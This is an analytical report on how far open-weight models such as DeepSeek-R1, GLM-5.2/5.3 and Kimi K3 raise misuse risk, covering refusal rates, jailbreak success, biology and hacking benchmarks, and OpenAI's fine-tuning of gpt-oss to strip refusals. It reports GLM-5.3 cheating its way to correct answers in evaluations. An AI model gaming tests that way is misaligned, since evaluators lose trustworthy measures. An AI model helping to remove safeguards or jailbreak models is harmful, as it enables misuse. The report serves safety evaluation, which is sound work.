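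| Model | Breaches of laws and company policies (5,694) | Help with cyberattacks (377) | Misuse of a code interpreter (500) | Jailbreaks (810) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.4% | 92.6% | 50.4% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.2% | 85.4% | 17.8% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1% | 72.9% | 29.6% | 82.1% |
| o3-mini | 29.9% | 19.1% | 4.6% | 56.6% |

All three open-weight models were far more compliant than o3-mini, but R1 was not consistently the worst of them. Of the three, it complied most often with requests for help with cyberattacks and least often with jailbreak prompts. Its eight-point advantage over Llama 3.3 on jailbreaks is too large to attribute to chance in a test of 810 prompts. The distilled 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which DeepSeek built from Llama 3.3, gave more unsafe answers than Llama 3.3 to plain requests in the first three tests.

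Outsiders can't see all of OpenAI's safety mechanisms, which weakens comparisons with o3-mini, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports ten times as many unsafe responses from R1 as from o3-mini, but it tested a beta version of o3-mini, and its researchers did not know whether OpenAI would keep the same guardrails in the public version. Some of the difference may therefore come from software around o3-mini rather than the model itself.

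*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecoms company China Unicom, found that R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions on a Chinese-language benchmark and gave harmful answers to none. V3 refused 59.8%, and Qwen1.5-32B, the best of the older Chinese models tested, refused 77.7%. The benchmark follows a Chinese government standard for AI services, so it covers different topics from HarmBench. One question is whether a person who posts evidence that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines is inciting secession. R1 refused 94% of questions about violating approved values but only 32% of those about discrimination.

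Zhang and colleagues found that R1 refused more often than V3 but was worse at recognising risky content in multiple-choice questions, answering 71% correctly compared with V3's 84%. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), which used questions in Chinese and English, reports an attack success rate 30.4% higher for R1 than for V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. DeepSeek's own figures agree with these two papers, while Zhou and colleagues' results are mixed. It remains unclear whether reasoning training weakened the safeguards R1 inherited from V3.

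### Willingness and capability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in early February 2025 that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or can't easily find in textbooks. He said R1 had done worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating this information.

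Amodei gave no scores, number of questions or comparison models, and didn't name the version of the model. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he used the interview to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He also said he did not think today's models were literally dangerous in this way, though they might be later that year or the next.

His account conflates whether a model can provide information that is hard to find elsewhere with whether it has blocks against providing it. The result he reported concerns only the blocks, but uplift depends on both. A model that complied with every request but only repeated what a web search returns would have an attack success rate of 100% and give no uplift over internet search. A model that refused nine requests in ten but gave expert advice on the tenth could be much more dangerous.

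Enkrypt AI's test of chemical, biological and cybersecurity questions shows that an answer can count as a safety failure yet give an attacker little help. R1 produced content on these subjects in 13% of attacks, about twice GPT-4o's rate and 3.5 times o1's. The company's press release gave the example of R1 explaining how mustard gas reacts with DNA. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* pointed out that scientists have known about these reactions for years, so someone with a search engine would gain little from the explanation.

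Cisco's scores can't show that R1 raised the misuse baseline. Llama 3.1 405B already answered 48 of Cisco's 50 requests, so greater willingness to answer could add at most two. If R1 raised the baseline for people prepared to use jailbreaks, it must have done so by giving better answers, and Cisco's attack success rate does not measure answer quality.

Zhou and colleagues compared the quality of R1's and V3's answers to requests that both models had answered unsafely. They scored the answers with two reward models, which are trained to predict how helpful a person would find a text, and R1's answers scored higher. In 200 simulated phishing conversations, R1 averaged 2.89 out of 5 for social-engineering skill, against 2.17 for V3 and 1.61 for Llama 3.3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on other models, including the small Llama 3.1 8B.

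These results are better evidence of a change in the baseline than any refusal rate, because they suggest that R1 was more useful to someone planning harm when it did not refuse. The evidence is still indirect, because a reward model can give a high score to an answer that is detailed and well organised but wrong, and Llama 3.3 graded the phishing attempts, which involved no real victims. Scoring models directly on difficult technical tasks is a better way to compare their capabilities.

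Refusal scores apply only to the weights as released, before anyone trains the safeguards away. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found in *Illusory Safety* (2025) that customers could also remove the safeguards of closed models that developers let them fine-tune. Retraining can also make models safer. China Unicom's researchers report in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) that they made the R1 models significantly safer without a notable loss of reasoning ability, and they published the results for anyone to use. But people planning harm would presumably choose a different version. For a skilled and determined group, it makes sense to compare models with their refusals removed, as OpenAI later did when it compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with R1-0528.

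### Whether weak defaults make misuse easier

*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that R1's weak and alterable safeguards create a far greater risk of exploitation. The argument is strongest for people who lack the skill or determination to alter the model themselves, which describes most people. Retraining the full R1 takes expertise and even more hardware than running it, and finding a working jailbreak takes at least some patience. Neither is necessary if the model complies with the first request. Murphy and colleagues had doubts about safeguards, but they still urged developers of closed models to add basic protections because these raise the sophistication an attacker needs.

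DeepSeek's own results support this case better than Cisco's do. Without jailbreaks, the unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's questions, against 13.8% for Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight model that was already available, so a casual user would have met fewer refusals from R1. The problem continued after R1. NIST later reported that GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese open-weight model, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models did.

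But the casual user could also have picked a different model, so the baseline for this person is the most permissive capable model available, which need not be Qwen or Llama. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, V3 helped with 85% of plain requests about cyberattacks and R1 with 93%. On the much larger set of legal and policy questions, R1 was less permissive than V3. R1's weak defaults therefore differed little even from those of DeepSeek's previous model. The bigger change was that a model with such weak defaults could now, by DeepSeek's account, reason about as well as o1.

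It is also unclear how many people stronger default refusals would have stopped. Cisco's researchers broke R1's safeguards on 50 requests for less than a dollar each, though they had expertise and specialist software. In *Security Stress Test*, a 2026 test of the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research group FAR.AI, low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. If jailbreaks are that easy, default refusals mainly deter people who don't try to get around them. That could still prevent a good deal of harassment and petty fraud, which take little effort. Refusals offer less protection against biological weapons, because anyone willing to spend months in a laboratory is unlikely to give up after a chatbot's first refusal.

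An uplift trial could measure how much R1's default refusal behavior matters. Researchers would give one group of novices R1 as released, a second group R1 with stronger refusals, and a third group an older open-weight model, then compare their success on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. None of R1's testers in 2025 ran such a trial. Their results show that R1 would often answer harmful requests, but not how much more people could do with the answers.

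## Capability tests: how far open-weight models moved between 2024 and 2026

Refusal tests did not show whether R1's answers were more useful than those of Llama 3.1 405B. Scores for both models on the same hard biology and hacking tests would largely answer this, but the evidence is scattered. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined Llama's knowledge of how to build pathogens but did not include R1. OpenAI tested the updated R1-0528 on biology alongside other models from mid-2025. The British and American governments' latest hacking tests cover open-weight models from 2026. Llama and R1 have both been scored on the same scale of general ability, but this is a rougher guide.

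### Llama 3.1 405B and R1 on one scale

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its October 2025 figures, Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.05 and R1 scored 137.97. That 10-point rise took six months. For comparison, about 6 points separate the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from the first GPT-4o.

R1 accounts for only part of the rise, because DeepSeek-V3, which came out 25 days earlier, already scored 132.34. R1 scored 10 points higher than Llama but less than 6 points higher than V3, and an assessor in January 2025 could have justified using either model as the baseline.

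The smaller distilled versions of R1 may have mattered more than the full model. Epoch AI gives the 70-billion-parameter version a score of 136.37, which is 1.6 points below the full R1 and 8 points above Llama 3.1 405B. It needs about a tenth of the full R1's memory, so people who could already run a 70-billion-parameter model could get most of the improvement without buying new hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

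These results don't directly measure ability in biology or hacking. R1's training centred on mathematics and coding, so its general score may have risen faster than its ability to troubleshoot a virology experiment or break into a network.

### Measuring the lag in months

Index points are hard to interpret, so analysts often convert them into the number of months an open model lags behind closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines this lag as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

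The table applies the rule to Epoch AI's October 2025 scores.

| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (23 July 2024) | 128.05 | GPT-4o (13 May 2024), 128.42 | 10 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3 (26 December 2024) | 132.34 | o1-preview (12 September 2024), 134.62 | 15 weeks |
| DeepSeek-R1 (20 January 2025) | 137.97 | o1 (17 December 2024), 140.56 | 5 weeks |
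| R1-0528 (28 May 2025) | 139.63 | o1 (17 December 2024), 140.56 | 23 weeks |

OpenAI's April 2024 update of GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.66, just below the threshold of 128.05. GPT-4o passed that threshold in May, 71 days before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

The method is sensitive to small differences in score. Epoch AI also lists the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, before Meta trained it to follow instructions, at 129.73. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, was the first closed model to score higher than that, so a change of less than 2 points cuts Llama's lag from ten weeks to under five. The lag also varies sharply between releases. R1 was five weeks behind, but its update was more than five months behind because it scored only slightly higher than R1 and still below o1.

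An open model can have a short lag and still be well behind the best closed model. In yaroslavvb's data from June 2026, which use a different index, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model by then scored 60.

Epoch AI has published several estimates over the years:

| Published | Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
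| November 2024 | General benchmarks | About 1 year |
| October 2025 | ECI | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | ECI, models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| October 2026 | ECI for cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

The drop from a year to three months is partly due to a change of method. Time, reporting the first estimate, noted that Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the original GPT-4. That count runs from a closed model's release until an open model catches up. Llama was better than the original GPT-4 when it came out, so counting from when a closed model first reached Llama's own score gives ten weeks. The two ECI averages are more comparable, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) describes the gap as slightly larger than the one Epoch AI found the year before.

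Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months when the questions were public but 8 to 10 months when they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which would explain the difference. Poor hosting may account for some of the lag on private benchmarks, because testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of R1, which supports the view that R1 was an unusually large step for open-weight models, at least in general ability.

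### Biology: what Llama 3.1 405B could already explain

*Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that safety assessments had underestimated the danger from models already in use. Brent and McKelvey tested three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not include R1, which had been out for five months when the paper appeared in June 2025.

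Brent and McKelvey mainly challenged the argument that a chatbot can't teach someone to make a biological weapon because the work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by hand and can't easily put into words. They cited people who carried out complex technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. They also reviewed attempts to document how scientists construct pathogens, to show that text can convey such work. From this they drew up a list of "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, that a language model can describe. Using this list, they judged that all three models could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

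The finding is relevant to the baseline because Llama was downloadable and did as well as the two closed models on this judgment. If Brent and McKelvey are right, anyone with the hardware has had this guidance since July 2024.

A model can give accurate guidance without providing uplift. The earlier RAND trial with 45 participants found no measurable change in risk. The two results are compatible because the trial concerned what people do with a model's explanations rather than what the model can explain.

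The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can follow written instructions, but he did so without a language model, which supports the argument that the internet baseline was already dangerous. Making explosives is also a different skill from keeping a virus alive in cell culture. The later laboratory trial with 153 novices tested this question more directly, but its interval was wide enough to be consistent with either side's view.

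Peppin and colleagues, whose more reassuring review first appeared six months before Brent and McKelvey's paper, had asked for a robust way to test how a model would increase the risk. A framework for judging a model's explanations is part of such a test, but it still needs a comparison group. Brent and McKelvey want better benchmarks. On RAND's page for the paper, they propose basing these on the structure of the task, so that testers can see which elements a model can help with. They also warn that benchmarks alone may not prevent a catastrophe.

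Their test can't show whether R1 raised the baseline, because Llama had already passed it. A graded test, on which a better model could score higher, would be more informative, and OpenAI ran one in August 2025 on tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that R1-0528 performed comparably to OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that the best models came within five percentage points of estimated expert performance. So by mid-2025, a downloadable model was at least in the same range as the leading ones on written questions about laboratory problems. Zhang gives no Llama score, so it is unclear how much models had improved since 2024.

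There is less public evidence about biology in 2026. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June of that year. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, citing a TechCrunch report, said GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it, so the estimated gap between those two models is shaky.

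GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, so refusals can't have lowered its score on them. In CAISI's tests, however, it blocked some sensitive biology questions.

### Hacking tests in 2026

The evidence on hacking is better, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used similar tests on many models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) reports that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months. R1 and R1-0528 were both released in that period, although AISI doesn't name the models it tested. If R1 was typical, it was much further behind in hacking than the five weeks its general score suggests.

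AISI then tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The tasks ranged from problems that suit a technical person with little security experience to eight that normally require an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models from four months earlier. V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

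The second was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts without human help. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

From these results, AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, less than in 2025. That range slightly understates V4-Pro's lag on the network test. V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out, so the lag was more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

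The US government reached a similar view of GLM-5.2. NIST reported that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, though well below the strongest closed American models.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can tolerate many failed attempts may get better value from a weaker model at a seventieth of the price. People who run the weights on their own machines would face different costs.

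#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two governments released their findings on 23 July. Their assessment compared the model with the open-weight frontier a few days before anyone could download it, unlike most of the research that NTIA described in 2024.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tasks with full code execution (of 41) | Average step reached on the network (of 32) |
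|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, average | Closed | 76.2% | 20 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% | 0 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% | Not given | 11 |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported the exact percentages in the third column. These come from ExploitBench alone, not from an overall measure of hacking. Carnegie Mellon University's benchmark has 41 tasks on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that a model earns credit for each stage on the way to a working exploit. Kimi K3 could therefore score 32% without ever reaching the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

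The 44-point gap shows how far Kimi K3 was from the frontier. For the misuse baseline, GLM-5.2 is the more relevant comparison because people could already download it. Kimi K3 scored 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and completed six more steps on the network.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, someone who ran the model ten times would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had directed it to and given it initial access.

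The American models in these tests ran without the system-level safeguards that their public versions have. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

#### GLM-5.3 and after

Kimi K3 soon lost its lead to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which CAISI rated by mid-September as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits by itself. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April because of this ability. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent evidence is consistent with their findings. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier.

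*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test on the Firefox browser. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Two months earlier, Kimi K3 had failed to produce a complete exploit in a different test of 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 had the advantage of published fixes, which show where the flaws are, but the results suggest that open-weight models had improved considerably.

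The next release may not be better at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities. If the reduction survives further training by users, the new weights would leave the hacking baseline where GLM-5.3 set it, but they can't lower it because GLM-5.3 is still available.

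Llama 3.1 405B and R1 have both fallen far behind newer open-weight models. In May 2026, before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out, Epoch AI put R1-0528 at 142.19 on a re-estimated version of its index and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.60. A developer that still compared its model with R1 would therefore report a much bigger increase in capability than one that used GLM-5.3.

### What the benchmarks leave out

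Biology benchmarks consist of questions and answers, so, like Meta's planning exercise, they leave out materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Written troubleshooting tests come closest to measuring laboratory skill, but they include a clear description of the problem. In a laboratory, a novice may not know which details to describe to the model.

The hacking tests have comparable gaps. "The Last Ones" starts after the attacker has entered the network, and its designers built in a route to the end. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This affects the calculation about repeated attempts, because a real company might notice the first failed attack and block the next nine. Even with the Firefox exploits, which worked on real software, an attacker would need a way to reach victims before the update did.

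Scores can also misrepresent the skill they are meant to measure. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 carried out some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in other evaluations. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model reached some right answers by cheating. Testers may count such answers as hacking ability unless they read through what the model did.

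Other omissions make the models look less dangerous than they are. AISI did not tune its software for each open-weight model, as an attacker could, and thinks it slightly underestimated the models as a result. The network tests also measure what a model can do alone, but GLM-5.2 could save a skilled attacker several hours of work even if it stalled at step 11.

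## Worst-case fine-tuning: OpenAI's gpt-oss compared with DeepSeek-R1-0528

Capability tests usually score a model as its developer released it, but people who download the weights can train it further to stop it refusing or to make it better at a harmful task. Before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much difference such training would make. It retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared the result with its own closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528.

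Few developers had done anything like this. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper describing the study, that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that Meta and DeepSeek had not visibly considered what malicious fine-tuning could do to their models. That is a little harsh on Meta, which ran its phishing and hacking trials on versions of Llama without some of their protections, though it had not trained Llama to be better at either task.

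In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. The models' dangerous capabilities in biochemistry and hacking rose substantially, and the increase was greater in larger models.

### What OpenAI did and asked

Wallace and colleagues first trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then made a biology version, trained to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, and a hacking version, trained on security exercises. OpenAI did not release either version.

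Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps a few million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than anything most attackers have.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks two questions about the altered model:

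- **Absolute:** could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking? "High" is a fixed level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.
- **Relative:** would releasing gpt-oss-120b significantly advance the frontier of biological capability among open models?

The answers can differ. A model might reach "High" while adding no capability beyond an existing open-weight model, or it might be far ahead of every other open-weight model and still be well below "High".

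### The biology scores

Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests. The tacit-knowledge test is multiple-choice. The long-form test requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and a language model grades them. In ProtocolQA, the model has to work out what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but scientists wrote its questions from procedures they had used themselves that are not available online.

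| Model (scores in %) | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| With refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| With refusals removed and browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| With refusals removed, browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
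| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | About 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals, it scored 62.5%. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed this capability.

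The human figures were calculated in different ways. On tacit knowledge, 80% is the score of the answers most experts chose, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. The TroubleshootingBench figure is also the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42%. The fully altered model therefore outscored most individual experts on tacit knowledge and far outscored experts on the long-form questions, but it scored much lower than the human reference levels for finding errors in laboratory procedures.

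### Whether the altered model reached "High"

In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it makes novices meaningfully more able to create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either area.

Wallace and colleagues support this mainly by comparing the altered gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High". The altered model generally scored lower than o3. They write that it beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, but the scores put o3 ahead by 1.2 points, and o3 also ranks first on that test in the model card.

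The reasoning is sound if o3 was below the threshold and the tests measure what matters. But the altered gpt-oss was only 0.5 points behind o3 on the long-form questions, and both models scored above or near the experts on every test except the two on laboratory procedures. The altered gpt-oss trailed o3 by 11 and 6.5 points on those two. So the claim that gpt-oss was safely below "High" depends mostly on its poor performance at finding errors in procedures.

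A stronger attack could also have produced higher scores. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data were fairly small and their tools simple, and that adding more specialist text before the final training might help. They found some evidence that more specialist text would not easily raise scores. OpenAI had given gpt-oss about half as much biology-related text as its closed model o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well on biology after similar refusal training. Having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer did not help either. If a stronger attack was still possible, the results would make the altered model look safer in absolute terms than it was.

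### The hacking results

Fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking made very little difference. OpenAI tested it on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a program or system to find a hidden string of text. It reported that the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 and slightly above the original gpt-oss, a gain within the margin of error. Each model had 12 attempts at each challenge.

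OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. None of the models succeeded without help. Wallace and colleagues imply in the paper that there were some successes with hints, but the model card reports none.

Most failures came from general weaknesses in working independently. The models wasted time on slow commands, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches. Browsing didn't help much, and the original gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Other methods of improving performance added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay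 unnoticed on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3 on hacking, not with R1-0528. They can therefore support the claim that gpt-oss was below "High", but not a claim about how it compared with other open-weight models.

The hacking results also went out of date quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. That December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that its coming models were likely to reach the "High" level. These were closed models, but in AISI's later tests on short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released 4 and 5 months before them. An attacker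 who wanted a better hacking model in 2026 could download a newer one instead of spending millions on fine-tuning gpt-oss.

### Whether gpt-oss advanced the open-weight frontier

On three of the four biology tests, the fully altered gpt-oss scored higher than all three open-weight models it was compared with. Its lead over the best of them was about 1 point on tacit knowledge, 4 on ProtocolQA and 7 on TroubleshootingBench. R1-0528 and Qwen 3 Thinking scored higher on the fourth test, the long-form questions, but Wallace and colleagues judged those differences to be within the noise.

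The leads on laboratory procedures rest on few questions. ProtocolQA has 108, so a 4.4-point lead is fewer than five questions. Removing the refusals from gpt-oss lowered its ProtocolQA score by 4 points, even though the released model never refused on that test, which suggests scores can move about that much for reasons unrelated to an attacker's training. OpenAI scored the models on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions, so a 7.3-point lead is about four questions. Wallace and colleagues call that lead statistically significant, but with so few questions it might not hold on a different set.

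SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio finished the tests before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so R1-0528 was the only open-weight model it compared with gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" but would not significantly advance the frontier. They called its marginal risk over existing open-weight models minimal. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. In the version published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, they describe the net new harm from the release as limited.

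The model card answers the relative question more bluntly, with "no", and says that on most tests the default performance of at least one existing open model came near that of the altered gpt-oss. This is fair for tacit knowledge and the long-form questions, arguable for ProtocolQA and wrong for TroubleshootingBench, where the altered gpt-oss scored 7 points above the best open-weight rival's 18. The paper makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level the released gpt-oss reached without browsing.

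Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on the relative question alone, because a series of small advances could eventually take open-weight models to "High". The absolute test is meant to prevent this, but it can do so only if OpenAI applies it to every release and withholds any model that fails.

### Whether the comparison was fair

OpenAI did not treat the models equally in the biology tests:

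| Model | How OpenAI dealt with refusals | Web browsing | Extra biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully altered gpt-oss-120b | Trained them away | Yes | Yes |
| o3 | Used a version without them | Yes | No |
| R1-0528 | Used jailbreak prompts | Only in SecureBio's tests | No |
| Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | Used jailbreak prompts | No | No |

According to the web version of the model card, OpenAI used the jailbreak prompts on the long-form questions, the only one of the four tests where refusals were common. Wallace and colleagues also repeated questions until they got an answer that was not a refusal. R1's poor record at refusing harmful requests therefore gave it no special advantage over the other models. But a jailbreak prompt may distract a model or make its answers worse, and training can remove refusals with fewer of these side effects.

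Browsing made a bigger difference, raising gpt-oss's tacit-knowledge score by 8.4 points, more than its entire lead over R1-0528. The three rivals took that test without a browser. In SecureBio's tests, OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product, as a stand-in for R1 with browsing. On a test of rare expert knowledge, R1-0528 alone scored 26.7% and the Perplexity product scored 43.1%, according to Paper Notes' summary of the study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The substitute is imperfect, since Wallace and colleagues write only that Perplexity had implied its product was built on R1, and the statements they cite date from early 2025, before R1-0528 existed. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that the substitution added some uncertainty.

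The direction of the resulting bias is easy to work out. Let G be the altered gpt-oss's score, B the best existing open-weight model's measured score, and B\* the score that an equally determined attacker could get from an existing open-weight model. Then:

measured advance = G − B

true advance = G − B\*

B\* can't be lower than B, because the attacker could always leave the existing model as it is. OpenAI's comparison therefore exaggerated gpt-oss's advance by B\* − B. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the other models' worst-case capabilities. This exaggeration makes a finding of little added risk more convincing.

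The table of scores allows a more equal comparison, because gpt-oss with its refusals removed, but without browsing or extra biology training, was in roughly the same condition as R1-0528. R1-0528 scored 1.7 points higher on tacit knowledge, 11.9 higher on the long-form questions and 1.3 higher on ProtocolQA, but 5.3 lower on TroubleshootingBench. With browsing and extra training, R1-0528 would have kept those leads if it had gained as much as gpt-oss did, but nobody knows whether it would have. OpenAI had already taught gpt-oss to use a browser, which may have made its gains easier to achieve. However, Dombrowski and colleagues' results suggest that a much larger model such as R1 might have more hidden capability to recover.

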